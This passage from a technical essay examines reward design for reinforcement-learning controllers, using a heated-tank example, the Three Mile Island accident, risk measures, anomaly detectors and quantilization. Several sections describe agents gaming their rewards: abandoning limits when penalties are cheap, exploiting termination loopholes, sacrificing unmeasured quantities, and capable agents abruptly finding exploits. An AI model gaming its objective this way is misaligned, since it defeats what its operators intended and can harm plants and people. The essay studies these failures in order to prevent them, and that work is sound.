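With $P = 20$, this gives 62.0 °C. The tank is then outside the box 2.1% of the time, or about 30 minutes a day, and the expected cost is 12.5 per hour. Holding 68 °C, as the operators did, costs 18 per hour, so the agent saves almost a third by its own measure.

The agent can also turn the heater off, which costs nothing in heating and $P$ in penalties. If $P$ is less than the cost of the best set-point near the box, the agent should abandon the box:

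| Penalty $P$ (also the cost per hour at 50 °C) | Best set-point near the box | Cost per hour there | Where the agent settles | Time outside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.2 °C | 11.8 | 50 °C | 100% |
| 12 | 61.8 °C | 12.2 | 50 °C | 100% |
| 13 | 61.8 °C | 12.3 | 61.8 °C | 3.5% |
| 20 | 62.0 °C | 12.5 | 62.0 °C | 2.1% |
| 100 | 62.7 °C | 13.0 | 62.7 °C | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 63.5 °C | 13.7 | 63.5 °C | 0.03% |

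The agent does equally well with either option when $P$ is about 12.2. Raising $P$ from just below that value to just above it takes the tank from never being in range to being in range more than 96% of the time. Results from Sun and colleagues' simulated reactor were also sensitive to the penalty weight.

A change in the price of heat can cross this threshold even if the penalty stays the same. Only the ratio of $P$ to the price matters, so with $P = 20$ the agent would turn off the heater if the price rose by about 64%. An engineer who tested the agent at the old price would have seen it stay near 62 °C.

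Raising the penalty reduces the time outside the box but does little to make the agent run the system as the operators did. It takes a penalty of about 670,000 per hour to bring the agent to 65 °C, and no penalty would bring it to 68 °C. This is because the temperature is least likely to leave the box when held at the midpoint, 67.5 °C, and going higher raises both the heating cost and the risk of a penalty.

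An agent with better control runs the tank closer to the limit. If it learns to halve the variation in temperature, its best set-point at $P = 20$ falls from 62.0 to 61.2 °C, because it needs less margin. Capping the time spent outside the box has a similar effect to penalizing it. If the tank may be outside the box 1% of the time, the cheapest set-point is 62.3 °C, which uses the whole allowance. A cap on average cost can also permit a rare disaster.

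To get the agent near 68 °C, the designer has to put that preference into the reward. Adding half the squared distance from 68 °C to the hourly cost would move the best set-point to 67 °C, but someone has to choose the factor of one half.

### Adding a penalty or replacing the objective

The tank agent can abandon the box because its reward adds the penalty to the heating cost, so a large enough saving pays for the violation. A designer can instead withhold the reward for saving energy whenever the tank is out of range. Wolgast and Nieße (2024), in *Learning the Optimal Power Flow*, compared the two designs for electricity grids, where an agent has to set generators so that the grid runs cheaply and voltages and line loads stay within limits. With $J$ as the cost of running the grid and $P(s)$ as the penalty for violations in state $s$, the rewards are

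$$R_{\text{added}} = -J(s) - P(s), \qquad R_{\text{replaced}} = \begin{cases} -J(s) + k & \text{if every limit holds} \\ -P(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant $k$ is there to make every permitted state score higher than every forbidden one.

For the tank, heating inside the box costs at most 25 per hour, so $k = 25$ is enough. With a penalty of only 5, the agent now settles at 62.0 °C and is outside the box 2.3% of the time, whereas with an added penalty of 5 it turned off the heater. If it leaves the box, it now incurs the penalty and loses the 13 per hour it was earning inside. The replaced objective keeps the agent from abandoning the box, but it still settles near the edge because cheaper states inside the box score higher.

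Wolgast and Nieße trained agents on two simulated grid problems, with ten training runs for each design. In the first, the agent controlled voltages with five generators, and random trials showed that cheaper settings tended to break fewer limits. In the second, the agent divided production among 42 generators, and cheaper settings tended to break more limits.

On the voltage problem, an agent with a high added penalty had lower costs and fewer violations than one with a moderate version of the replaced objective. On the production problem, the two kinds of agent broke limits about equally often, in 0.126% and 0.097% of test cases, but the one with the replaced objective found cheaper solutions. When cost and limits conflict, an agent with an added penalty tends to sacrifice whichever has the lower weight. An agent with a replaced objective learns to satisfy the limits first and then to save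 money, but it gets less information about cost while still breaking limits.

Setting $k$ very high was risky. Wolgast and Nieße tried a version based on the worst cost in 1,000 random trials. It generally gave the fewest violations and the worst costs, but in two of the ten runs on the production problem, the trained agents broke limits in 26% and 69% of test cases. They recommended testing both designs, starting with the added penalty. They used only one learning algorithm and left methods designed for constrained problems to future work, so the study helps in choosing between penalties but doesn't show that penalties are the best approach.

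More recent work calculates how large a penalty must be. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, consider tasks with a goal, such as moving a vehicle to a position without a collision. A run ends when the agent reaches the goal, breaks a limit or runs out of time. They prove that the best policy under the reward is also the best policy for the original problem if three conditions hold:

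- The penalty for breaking a limit is larger than the reward for reaching the goal.
- The weight on running costs is smaller than the goal reward divided by $\tau$, the highest total cost of a run that obeys the limits.
- The agent gets no bonus for merely approaching the goal.

If reaching the goal earns 10 and a run that stays within the limits costs at most 40, the weight on cost must be below 0.25. Every such run that reaches the goal then scores above zero, while breaking a limit or giving up scores zero or less. The rules are useful because an engineer can check them, but the proof assumes a system without random variation. The tank's temperature varies at random, so the agent will be outside the box some of the time under any finite penalty.

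### When breaking a limit cancels a penalty

Some designs enforce limits by cutting off the agent's future reward when it breaks one. In the method known as Constraints as Terminations, each violation has a termination probability $\delta$ between 0 and 1, which grows with the size of the violation. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(\prod_{t' \le t} (1 - \delta_{t'})\Big)\, r_t\Big]$$

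A violation with $\delta = 0.25$ removes a quarter of the reward for that step and every later step, and a violation with $\delta = 1$ removes all of it. This deters violations as long as the agent has positive rewards to lose.

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, found a fault in combining this method with penalties. Suppose a robot earns 1 for progress in a step and loses 3 for using too much power, so the step is worth 1 − 3 = −2. If the robot also breaks a strict limit, the method multiplies this sum by $1 - \delta = 0$, which cancels the penalty and makes the step worth 0. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that excessive power use and broken limits often occur together, because fast, forceful movements use a lot of power and tend to break limits on joint speed and torque.

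Whether the robot gains overall depends on its later rewards, because the violation reduces those too. If the step is worth $r$ and the rest of the run is worth $V$, then breaking the limit changes the total by

$$(1 - \delta)(r + \gamma V) - (r + \gamma V) = -\delta\,(r + \gamma V)$$

An agent gains by violating a limit when $r + \gamma V$ is negative. With no discounting, a robot that expects to earn 5 more after a step worth −2 would lose 3 by breaking a strict limit, while one that expects to lose another 4 would gain 6. The second case is more likely early in training, when a robot can't yet do its task and collects mostly penalties.

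The tank agent would face the same incentive if leaving the box ended the run. Staying near 62 °C reduces the agent's reward by about 12 per hour for as long as the run lasts, while leaving incurs a single penalty of 20. In any run longer than two hours, the agent does better by leaving at once. For the same reason, it matters whether the agent is rewarded for being inside the box or penalised for being outside when a violation can shorten the run, although the choice makes no difference over runs of equal length. The Darmstadt team's reward included a penalty for ending a training run early, which reduces the incentive to leave.

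Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues repaired the fault by making every part of the reward zero or positive. Where a designer would normally subtract a penalty for some quantity $\psi$, such as power, they add a reward of

$$e^{-\psi/\mu}$$

This term equals 1 when $\psi$ is zero and falls towards 0 as $\psi$ grows, at a rate set by $\mu$. Because the rewards being multiplied are all positive, a violation can never raise the total. But the new form hardly distinguishes bad violations from very bad ones. Raising $\psi$ from zero to $\mu$ lowers the term by 0.63, while raising it from $3\mu$ to $4\mu$ lowers it by only 0.03. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues chose $\mu$ to suit the power levels they expected in normal operation.

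They tested the design on a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, which had to walk over Moon-like ground in lunar gravity and move its gripper to a target position and angle. On easy terrain, the gripper ended up 3.22 cm and 6.83° from its target on average. In 5,000 runs the robot never broke a strict limit, such as those on falling over or hitting something with its body. It broke some of the softer limits regularly:

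| Limit | Time in violation, all limits trained | Time in violation, soft limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Leg joints far from their normal position | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Feet slipping | 2.52% | 4.27% |
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |

The robot violated its walking-speed limit of 0.25 metres per second because the farthest targets were 2.5 metres away and runs lasted only 10 seconds. To reach those targets in time, it had to walk at the limit throughout. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues consider these violations an acceptable trade-off between respecting a soft limit and completing the task.

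Training with the soft limits reduced violations, but we can't tell how much the repair contributed, because the team didn't train a comparison robot with the same limits and ordinary penalties. The argument for the repair is therefore mainly mathematical. The method leaves another loophole, since $\delta$ depends only on the worst violation at each moment. Once the robot has broken one limit badly, it can break others less badly without further penalty.

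### Quantities that nobody measures

Even an agent that never leaves the box can damage something the reward leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that this must happen under some conditions. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, such as low energy use or the condition of a pump, and assume that people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute requires less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The agent raises its proxy reward as far as possible, but the proxy covers fewer than $L$ attributes and always increases with those it covers.

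Under these assumptions, if the agent settles in a state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy covers, which would improve its score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then ask when this does more harm than good. Their main theorem is that people's utility eventually falls below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and extreme trade-offs are always either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or takes more resources than the one before.

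Let $x \ge 0$ be energy savings and $y \ge 0$ the condition of the pump. Suppose $x^2 + y^2$ can be at most 100 and people value the sum $x + y$. The plant starts at $x = 2$ and $y = 9.8$, for a total of 11.8. An agent rewarded for energy savings alone first raises the total to 14.1, when $x$ and $y$ are both 7.1, and someone who stopped watching there would conclude that the proxy worked. The agent then keeps increasing $x$ until $x = 10$ and $y = 0$, where the total is 10, below its starting value.

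A box reward breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, because it stops increasing once the system is in range. At that point, the agent has no reason to run down or protect whatever the reward omits. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever $x$ is at least 6. An agent at $x = 6$ and $y = 8$, for a total of 14, has no reason to sacrifice the pump for further savings. It has no reason to look after the pump either, since it would earn the same reward at $x = 6$ and $y = 0$, where the total is only 6.

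The pressure returns when the designer adds a second objective that always rewards further improvement, such as a lower energy bill. The agent then sacrifices anything the box doesn't cover. The box's limits act as floors for the quantities it does cover. If the designer requires $y$ to be at least 5 and rewards energy savings, the agent stops at $x = 8.7$ and $y = 5$, for a total of 13.7 instead of 10. The theorem's worst case needs an attribute that can fall very far, so a well-placed floor under every important quantity would prevent it, but people have to know which quantities are important.

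The theorem describes an agent that optimises completely in a world with no slack, but real plants often have some. Luo and colleagues' cooling agent, for example, saved energy with no reported loss of comfort. While a system still has waste to remove, an agent can improve the proxy without making anything else worse. Early success is therefore weak evidence of what will happen once the easy savings are gone.

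An agent may also raise its reward by influencing a measurement instead of the quantity being measured. Skalse and colleagues treat this as a special case of reward hacking.

### Experiments with misspecified rewards

Pan and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how often a flawed reward leads to reward hacking. They built nine flawed proxies across four environments, trained agents on each proxy and measured the agents' performance on the true reward. They sorted the flaws into three kinds, which all have counterparts in the tank:

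| Kind of flaw | What is wrong with the proxy | A version for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | It covers the right aims but gives them the wrong relative importance | A penalty of 5 for leaving the box instead of 20 |
| Ontological | It uses a different quantity to represent the same aim | Temperature in place of the quality of the liquid |
| Scope | It measures the aim over only part of the system or period | One temperature sensor at the bottom of a tall tank |

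Skalse and colleagues report that optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine cases. The researchers had designed this small set of examples to be flawed, so the share is not an estimate of how often an ordinary industrial reward would fail. The result does show that a flawed reward often causes no visible harm, at least with the agents of that time.

Pan and colleagues also found that hacking could begin abruptly as agents became more capable. They called these shifts phase transitions: the agent's behaviour changed and the true reward dropped. Even if the proxy and true rewards had both improved with capability so far, the true reward could still fall in a more capable agent.

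*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a theoretical example of how a small flaw in a reward can be enough to make an agent fail. The agent can earn a large reward by reaching a final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can do so again. The flawed proxy also gives a small reward at a stage on the way to the goal, so an agent that maximises its average reward stays at that stage indefinitely and never reaches the goal. The same mistake is possible with temperature ranges, because operators usually keep a tank in range as a means to something else. If the reward for being in the warm-up range is slightly too high, a start-up agent could earn the most reward by never finishing the start-up.

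The tank also shows how an agent's behavior could change abruptly, though this may not be the mechanism behind Pan and colleagues' results. With a penalty of 5, the lowest cost is 5 per hour, at 50 °C. But an agent that starts at 68 °C and lowers the set-point a little at a time will stop at 61.2 °C, where the cost is 11.8, because the cost rises to 13.2 at 58.8 °C before it falls again. An agent that searches only nearby set-points will therefore appear to respect the box, while one that tries larger changes will discover that it can turn off the heater. Both have the same reward, so testing the weaker agent would not reveal this problem in the stronger one.

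## Why envelopes fail in rare conditions

An envelope inferred from an operator log is least reliable in faults, emergencies and other rare conditions. The log may contain no example of the condition, or it may contain one that the engineer's fitting procedure discards. The condition may also change what a measured variable means, so a limit that worked for years is now wrong.

### Conditions missing from the log

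Suppose the liquid entering the tank becomes contaminated about once every two years, at random times. If such events happen independently at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance that a log of $T$ years contains none is

$$\Pr(\text{no events}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

For a three-year log this is $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%. Rarer events are more likely to be missing:

| Length of log | Event once in 2 years | Event once in 10 years | Event once in 50 years |
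|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 90% | 98% |
| 3 years | 22% | 74% | 94% |
| 10 years | 0.7% | 37% | 82% |

A plant can also go wrong in many ways. If there are ten independent kinds of emergency, each occurring on average once every two years, the chance that a three-year log includes all ten is 8%.

Statisticians use the rule of three to judge how much an uneventful record proves. If an event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% bound on $p$:

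$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, the risk per start-up could still be as high as 1% after 300 uneventful start-ups, at 95% confidence. The exact formula is better when there are few trials, and it gives an upper bound of 15% for the 18 start-ups before the Texas City explosion. The rule also works for time: after three uneventful years, the rate could still be as high as one event a year.

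The trials have to be independent, and readings taken a minute apart are not. An engineer who counted each of the 1.6 million readings in a three-year log as a trial would conclude that the tank is contaminated at most 0.0002% of the time. But if the tank is contaminated once a year for six hours, it is contaminated 0.07% of the time, about 360 times that limit.

Longer logs may add little if the plant keeps visiting the same states. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, describe this problem in the cooling of data centres. Safety requirements limit what operators can try, so logs from routine, rule-based control have little variety and cover few combinations of state and action. An agent trained on such a log learns an estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$ of the return it will get after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Its average error is

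$$\epsilon(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \pi}\big[\, Q^\pi(s,a) - \hat Q(s,a) \,\big]$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the true expected return. The average runs over the states and actions that the agent's own policy produces, and the log may contain few of them. Zhang and colleagues offer poor coverage as a general observation about data centres, so their work doesn't show how thin a typical log is.

The agents were trained in a digital twin, a simulator that combines physical equations with plant data. After calibration on historical records, its average error on each of six quantities was between 0.5% and 2.9%. In the twin, the best agent used 4.09% less energy than rule-based control and always kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27 °C. Physical equations are a good reason to trust a simulator somewhat beyond its data, but agreement with historical records doesn't show how far beyond.

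### Working from five examples

An experiment on a tokamak, a fusion device that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields, tested a model in conditions where data were scarce. At the end of each run, or "shot", operators reduce the plasma's current and energy in a "rampdown", which pushes the plasma towards several stability limits. If the plasma becomes unstable, it can disrupt, or suddenly lose confinement, which can damage the machine.

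In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) trained a model of rampdowns at a Swiss tokamak on 311 past shots. Only five were near the high-performance conditions they were interested in, and all five had incomplete rampdowns. The team then used reinforcement learning with the model to plan how the current, heating and plasma shape should change over time. They programmed these plans into the tokamak before each shot, so the agent didn't react to the plasma during the shot.

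People chose the limits in the reward. One limited the plasma's density relative to a known approximate maximum, with a penalty weight of 1,000 above 80% of that maximum and 50,000 above the maximum. The model combined physical formulas with neural networks, and let one network change the predicted confinement times by at most 25% either way. This structure provided much of the information that five examples could not.

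Before the experiment, the standard rampdown disrupted at about 80 kiloamperes and 4 kilojoules. The goal was to get down to 40 kiloamperes and 0.5 kilojoules before disrupting. The first planned shot did so, but the plasma's position was poorly controlled, and the team spent two more shots fixing an old software fault. The fourth shot disrupted because a small error in the gap between the plasma and the wall made the plasma about ten times as unstable. Wang and colleagues then added random gap errors to the training, and later shots had similar errors without the same loss of stability.

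The last five shots all ended at low current and energy. Two of them started at 170 kiloamperes, about 20% above the earlier 140, and the team had no rampdown data at that higher current. In one of these, part of the heating failed and an instability appeared that the model did not include, but the plasma survived.

Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and two in two with a rate of up to 78%. Wang and colleagues also urge caution about their small sample. They cite JET, a larger tokamak in England, as evidence that small extrapolations can be dangerous. Raising the current there from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of shots that disrupted from about 20% to 50%. The experiment is encouraging evidence that a few examples can be enough when physics supplies what the examples lack. But the team learned about the gap error from a disruption,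 and a plant owner may not be able to risk one.

### Conditions that fitting discards

An envelope can leave out an emergency that was recorded in the log. Suppose the tank's liquid became contaminated once last year, and the operators flushed it for six hours at 40 litres a minute, twice the highest normal flow. An engineer now removes the highest 0.5% of the year's flow readings as outliers, which deletes 44 hours of readings, including the whole flush. The upper limit ends up at or below 20 litres a minute, so an agent that obeys it can't repeat the flush.

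The engineer would have to remove less than 0.07% of the readings to keep any of the flush. The flush's small share of the readings also causes trouble for methods that discard nothing but minimise average error. A model whose error is a hundred times larger during the flush than at other times has an average error only about 7% higher than if it were equally accurate throughout.

If the engineer keeps the readings, a box based on the highest one would permit 40 litres a minute every day, although the operators accepted that flow only because the liquid was contaminated. The engineer needs a separate flow limit for contaminated liquid, as the Darmstadt heating network had for each of its two modes, and the agent needs a signal for when that limit applies. The log's evidence for where to set the limit is six hours of one crew's response.

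### When a measurement changes its meaning

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania damaged a reactor partly because they kept the water level in one tank from getting too high. In this type of reactor, water circulates through the core under high pressure and carries heat to steam generators. The tank, called the pressurizer, is connected to this circuit and controls its pressure. It holds water at the bottom and steam at the top.

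According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the vessel around the reactor core was always full of water in normal operation, so it had no instrument to show whether water covered the core. Staff assumed the core was covered as long as the water level in the pressurizer was high enough.

| Time from start | In the reactor | In the control room |
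|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Pumps stop sending water to the steam generators | The turbine shuts down automatically |
| 8 seconds | Pressure has risen and opened a relief valve; the reactor shuts down | Alarms begin |
| 13 seconds | The valve should close but sticks open, and coolant escapes | A light shows that the valve's power is off, so operators assume it has closed |
| 48 seconds | Pressure is falling | The pressurizer level begins to rise |
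| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start adding about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute | The level keeps rising |
| About 4½ minutes | Coolant is still escaping | Operators stop one emergency pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
| 5½ minutes | Coolant starts to boil, and steam pushes water into the pressurizer | Operators see a still higher level and drain off more water |
| 1 hour 13 minutes to 1 hour 40 minutes | The main coolant pumps vibrate because they are pumping steam as well as water | Operators switch off all four |
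| 2 hours 22 minutes | The leak ends | Operators close a backup valve |

More than a third of the coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes. As much as two-thirds of the core was later uncovered, and parts of it reached at least 1,900 °C. The core partially melted, but the NRC reports that the small release of radioactivity had no detectable health effects.

The level instrument was measuring the pressurizer correctly. Let $W$ be the volume of liquid water in the whole circuit, $V$ the volume of the circuit outside the pressurizer, and $B$ the volume of steam in that outside part. The amount of water in the pressurizer is then

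$$L = W - (V - B)$$

In normal operation $B$ is zero, so any loss of water lowers the level. Once the coolant boils, steam takes up space that liquid used to fill. If 10 cubic metres of water escape while 12 cubic metres of steam form outside the pressurizer, the pressurizer gains 2 cubic metres of water, and its level rises even though the reactor is losing coolant. Earlier in the accident, water from the pumps and the expansion of warming coolant had also raised the level.

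An engineer reading a log of normal running would have found no reason to distrust the pressurizer level. An agent rewarded for keeping that level in its usual range would have had the same reason as the operators to reduce the emergency flow. More data from normal running would not have helped, because $B$ would have been zero throughout. A technical superintendent told investigators that he had never before seen a very high level together with low pressure.

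Any description of normal behaviour holds only under certain assumptions. In *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection*, Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018) observed that the monitoring systems of the time did not check those assumptions. Their example is a robot built for level floors that has to work on a slope. At Three Mile Island, the assumption was that liquid water filled everything outside the pressurizer.

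Other readings did contain evidence of the leak. The temperature of the pipe below the relief valve was normally about 200 °F (93 °C), because a valve was leaking slightly, and reached 285 °F (141 °C) during the accident. A limit fitted to past readings would have flagged this. The operators had noticed a high temperature but thought the pipe was still cooling after the relief valve had opened briefly. They were also dealing with more than 100 alarms within minutes.

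### Emergencies that need a forbidden action

Operators had learned not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because a full pressurizer makes the pressure hard to control and may damage the system. This rule suited normal operation, but during the accident the reactor needed the emergency pumps at full flow even if the pressurizer filled. If the operators had left the pumps on, the accident would probably have been minor.

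A filter that kept the level in its normal range would have enforced the same mistake by rejecting a command to keep pumping and handing control to a backup controller designed to lower the level. The tank agent that can't flush contaminated liquid has the same problem on a smaller scale.

Gupta and colleagues distinguish a machine's normal operating conditions from the wider range it can withstand because of its built-in safety margin. An operator may push a robot to its limits in what they call a "completely rational act of desperation". Logs of normal operation contain little information about this wider range, so an engineer who wants to permit emergency actions has to find the limits in design calculations and tests. Gupta and colleagues suggest estimating how risk grows beyond the safety margin and considering how long the machine stays there, since revving a car's engine into the red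 for a moment is different from keeping it there.

Methods that make an agent cautious about unfamiliar conditions can also rule out emergency actions. Zhang and colleagues describe one such method, MOReL, in their data-centre study. The agent trains in a model where any poorly known combination of state and action ends the run with a fixed penalty, which stops it from exploiting errors in the model. But in an emergency where every available action is unfamiliar, all of them bring the same penalty, and the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

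### Averages that hide disasters

As in the earlier tank example, a cap on average cost lets a policy make up for one very bad day with many good ones. Suppose one policy costs 25 every day, and another costs nothing on 99 days out of 100 and 2,500 on the other day. Both have a mean daily cost of 25:

$$1 \times 25 = 25, \qquad 0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 2{,}500 = 25$$

Both satisfy a cap of 25, and if they earn the same reward, the agent's objective doesn't favour either. Subtracting a weighted cost from the reward doesn't distinguish them either, because the agent still maximises an average.

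A short trial would probably make the dangerous policy look better. Over 30 days, it has a 74% chance of costing nothing, while the steady policy costs 750. After 30 days without a disaster, the daily risk of one could still be as high as 9.5%, by the exact form of the rule of three. The trial would have to run for about 300 days to have a 95% chance of including at least one disaster.

Conditional value at risk looks only at the worst outcomes. For a daily cost $X$ and a share $\alpha$ of days, it is the average cost over the worst $\alpha$:

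$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_z \Big\{\, z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(X - z,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

The best value of $z$ is the cost at the boundary of the worst days, and the second term adds the average excess over that boundary on those days. For the steady policy, $z = 25$ and the excess is zero, so the result is 25 at every $\alpha$. For the worst 1% of days under the other policy, $z = 0$ and the result is 25/0.01 = 2,500.

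| Policy | Mean | Worst 10% of days | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 every day | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2,500 on one day in 100 | 25 | 250 | 500 | 2,500 |

A cap of 100 on the average of the worst 1% would therefore accept the steady policy and reject the other, but a cap on the probability of a violation might not. Wang and colleagues applied their penalties only where the chance of breaking a limit exceeded 5%. A disaster on 1% of days would pass such a test, however severe it was.

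Conditional value at risk still averages over the worst days. A cost of 250,000 on one day in 10,000 also has a mean of 25, and its average over the worst 1% of days is again 2,500. If people consider one enormous disaster worse than a hundred smaller ones with the same total cost, representing that preference requires a smaller $\alpha$ or a cost that grows faster than the damage.

Estimating the worst 1% from a log is also difficult. In three years of daily records, the worst 1% is 11 days, and there is a 90% chance that none of them includes an event that happens on average once in 10,000 days. When costs are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few huge losses make up much of the average, the estimate can be far too low.

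### Envelopes as anomaly detectors

An envelope can be useful in rare conditions if people treat it as a description of what is normal instead of what is acceptable. *Safety envelope for security* (Tiwari, Dutertre and colleagues, 2014) used one to detect attackers who feed false sensor readings to a control system. The envelope was learned from data recorded when nobody was attacking, and a monitor raised an alarm whenever the system left it. This use requires less information, because people can tell from a log that a state is unfamiliar even if the log contains no evidence about whether anyone would object to it.

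How familiar a state looks is not a reliable sign of whether it is safe. Gupta and colleagues stress that a robot can often behave abnormally without failing. The resulting false alarms overload operators and reduce their trust. Raising the alarm threshold reduces these false alarms, but it may also suppress a warning of real danger.

Newer detectors measure how unsure the agent is about the consequences of its own action. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, did this for simulated local electricity grids. Several neural networks each predict the whole range of returns that an action could bring, and each network makes several predictions with random parts of it switched off. With $P_1, \dots, P_B$ as these predictions and $\bar P$ as their average, Zhang separates two kinds of uncertainty:

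$$U_{\text{unfamiliar}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} W_2(P_b, \bar P)^2, \qquad U_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \operatorname{Var}(P_b)$$

$W_2$ measures the distance between two probability distributions. Suppose one network predicts with certainty that an action will have a cost of 5, and another predicts with certainty that the cost will be 95. Each prediction is 45 from their average of 50, so $U_{\text{unfamiliar}}$ is 45², or 2,025, and $U_{\text{chance}}$ is zero. The networks probably disagree because they lack data. If both instead predict an even chance of 5 or 95, the two values swap, because the networks agree that the outcome depends on chance.

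Zhang tested the detector with unusual demand, sudden losses of solar power, corrupted sensor readings and real data from other places. When the alarm threshold was low enough to catch 95% of unfamiliar episodes, 5.8% to 7.8% of normal episodes also set it off, depending on the number of networks. Simpler detectors did about as well, with false-alarm rates of 5.9% to 8.4%. The agent's uncertainty was better at predicting how much reward the agent would lose, with a rank correlation of 0.61, compared with −0.22 to −0.16 for the simpler detectors.

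A false-alarm rate of 6% is high when real emergencies are rare. If an unfamiliar day comes once in two years and the detector checks once a day, it would raise about 44 false alarms for each real one, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. Operators who investigated every alarm for a year might well find no real emergency.

Zhang's system responds to high uncertainty by handing control to a conventional optimiser that minimises the immediate operating cost within the grid's modelled limits. The threshold depends on what share of seriously bad states the designer is willing to miss:

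| Share of bad calibration states missed | Held-out episodes that used the optimiser | Excess violation cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

These are handover rates, not false-alarm rates. They suggest the detector can prevent much of the damage an agent would do in unfamiliar conditions if a good alternative is available. But Zhang set the threshold using invented stresses such as demand surges and price spikes, so the chosen miss rate may not hold for an emergency Zhang didn't simulate.

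### After the alarm

A detector can show that conditions are unusual without showing what people would want done about them. At Three Mile Island, an envelope covering pressure and water level together could have flagged the combination of low pressure and high level. But the low pressure was a reason to add water, while the high level was a reason to stop adding it. To choose correctly, someone had to work out that coolant was escaping.

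Stopping everything isn't always safe either. The reactor had shut down within eight seconds, but radioactive decay was still producing about 6% as much heat as fission had, and somebody had to keep removing it.

Even with a correct diagnosis, people have to decide which harm to accept. In Zhang's grid simulations, raising the relative weight on voltage violations from 0.75 to 2 cut their average size by about two-thirds but nearly tripled the average overload on lines and transformers. Measuring how unfamiliar the conditions are cannot determine which of these outcomes the people on the grid would prefer.

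People's priorities may also change in an emergency. The operators at Three Mile Island switched off the vibrating coolant pumps because they feared damage to the pumps and pipes. Most plant owners would want that on an ordinary day, but many would rather have risked the pumps when the core was about to be uncovered. A log of ordinary days would not show this preference, because nobody would have had to choose between the pumps and the core.

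## Limiting how hard the agent optimises

A proxy reward tends to match what people want under the conditions in which operators normally kept the plant. An agent that optimises hard may leave those conditions, and the reward can then stop matching what people want. One remedy is to keep the agent close to past behaviour and allow only small improvements on it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a theoretical argument for such limits in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent pursuing a fixed and slightly wrong objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something useful. The practical problem is how to measure and choose that amount.

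### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It starts from a base distribution $D$, which gives the probability that operators would take each action. The agent ranks these actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the probability, and picks one of the kept actions at random, weighted by $D$. If the log holds 1,000 comparable shifts and the proxy is a low energy bill, a 0.1-quantilizer copies one of the 100 cheapest shifts. With $q = 1$ it imitates the operators, and as $q$ shrinks it approaches always copying the cheapest shift in the log.

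Let $h(a) \ge 0$ be the harm from action $a$ that the proxy leaves out. Keeping a fraction $q$ of the probability and rescaling it to add up to 1 multiplies the probability of each kept action by at most $1/q$, so the quantilizer's distribution $Q$ satisfies $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[h]$$

With $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times the operators'. Suppose the tank's operators keep a spare pump warm but forget on one shift in ten, and each of those shifts carries an expected harm of 20. The operators' average is then 2 per shift. Leaving the pump cold saves energy, so the tenth of shifts that use the least energy are the ones when somebody forgot. The quantilizer copies only those shifts, so its expected harm is 20. If the harm were 2,000 on one shift in 1,000,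 the operators' average would still be 2 and the quantilizer's limit still 20, but an agent that chose that shift every time would cause a harm of 2,000 per shift.

The bound covers only a single choice. Suppose the operators have a one-in-ten chance of running the heater at full power in any given hour, independently of other hours, and that ten such hours in a row would crack the lining. The operators would crack it in one ten-hour shift out of ten billion. If full power scores best on the proxy, an agent that quantilizes each hour separately will choose it every hour. Quantilizing over whole shifts restores the factor-of-ten bound. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to whole policies and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing them.

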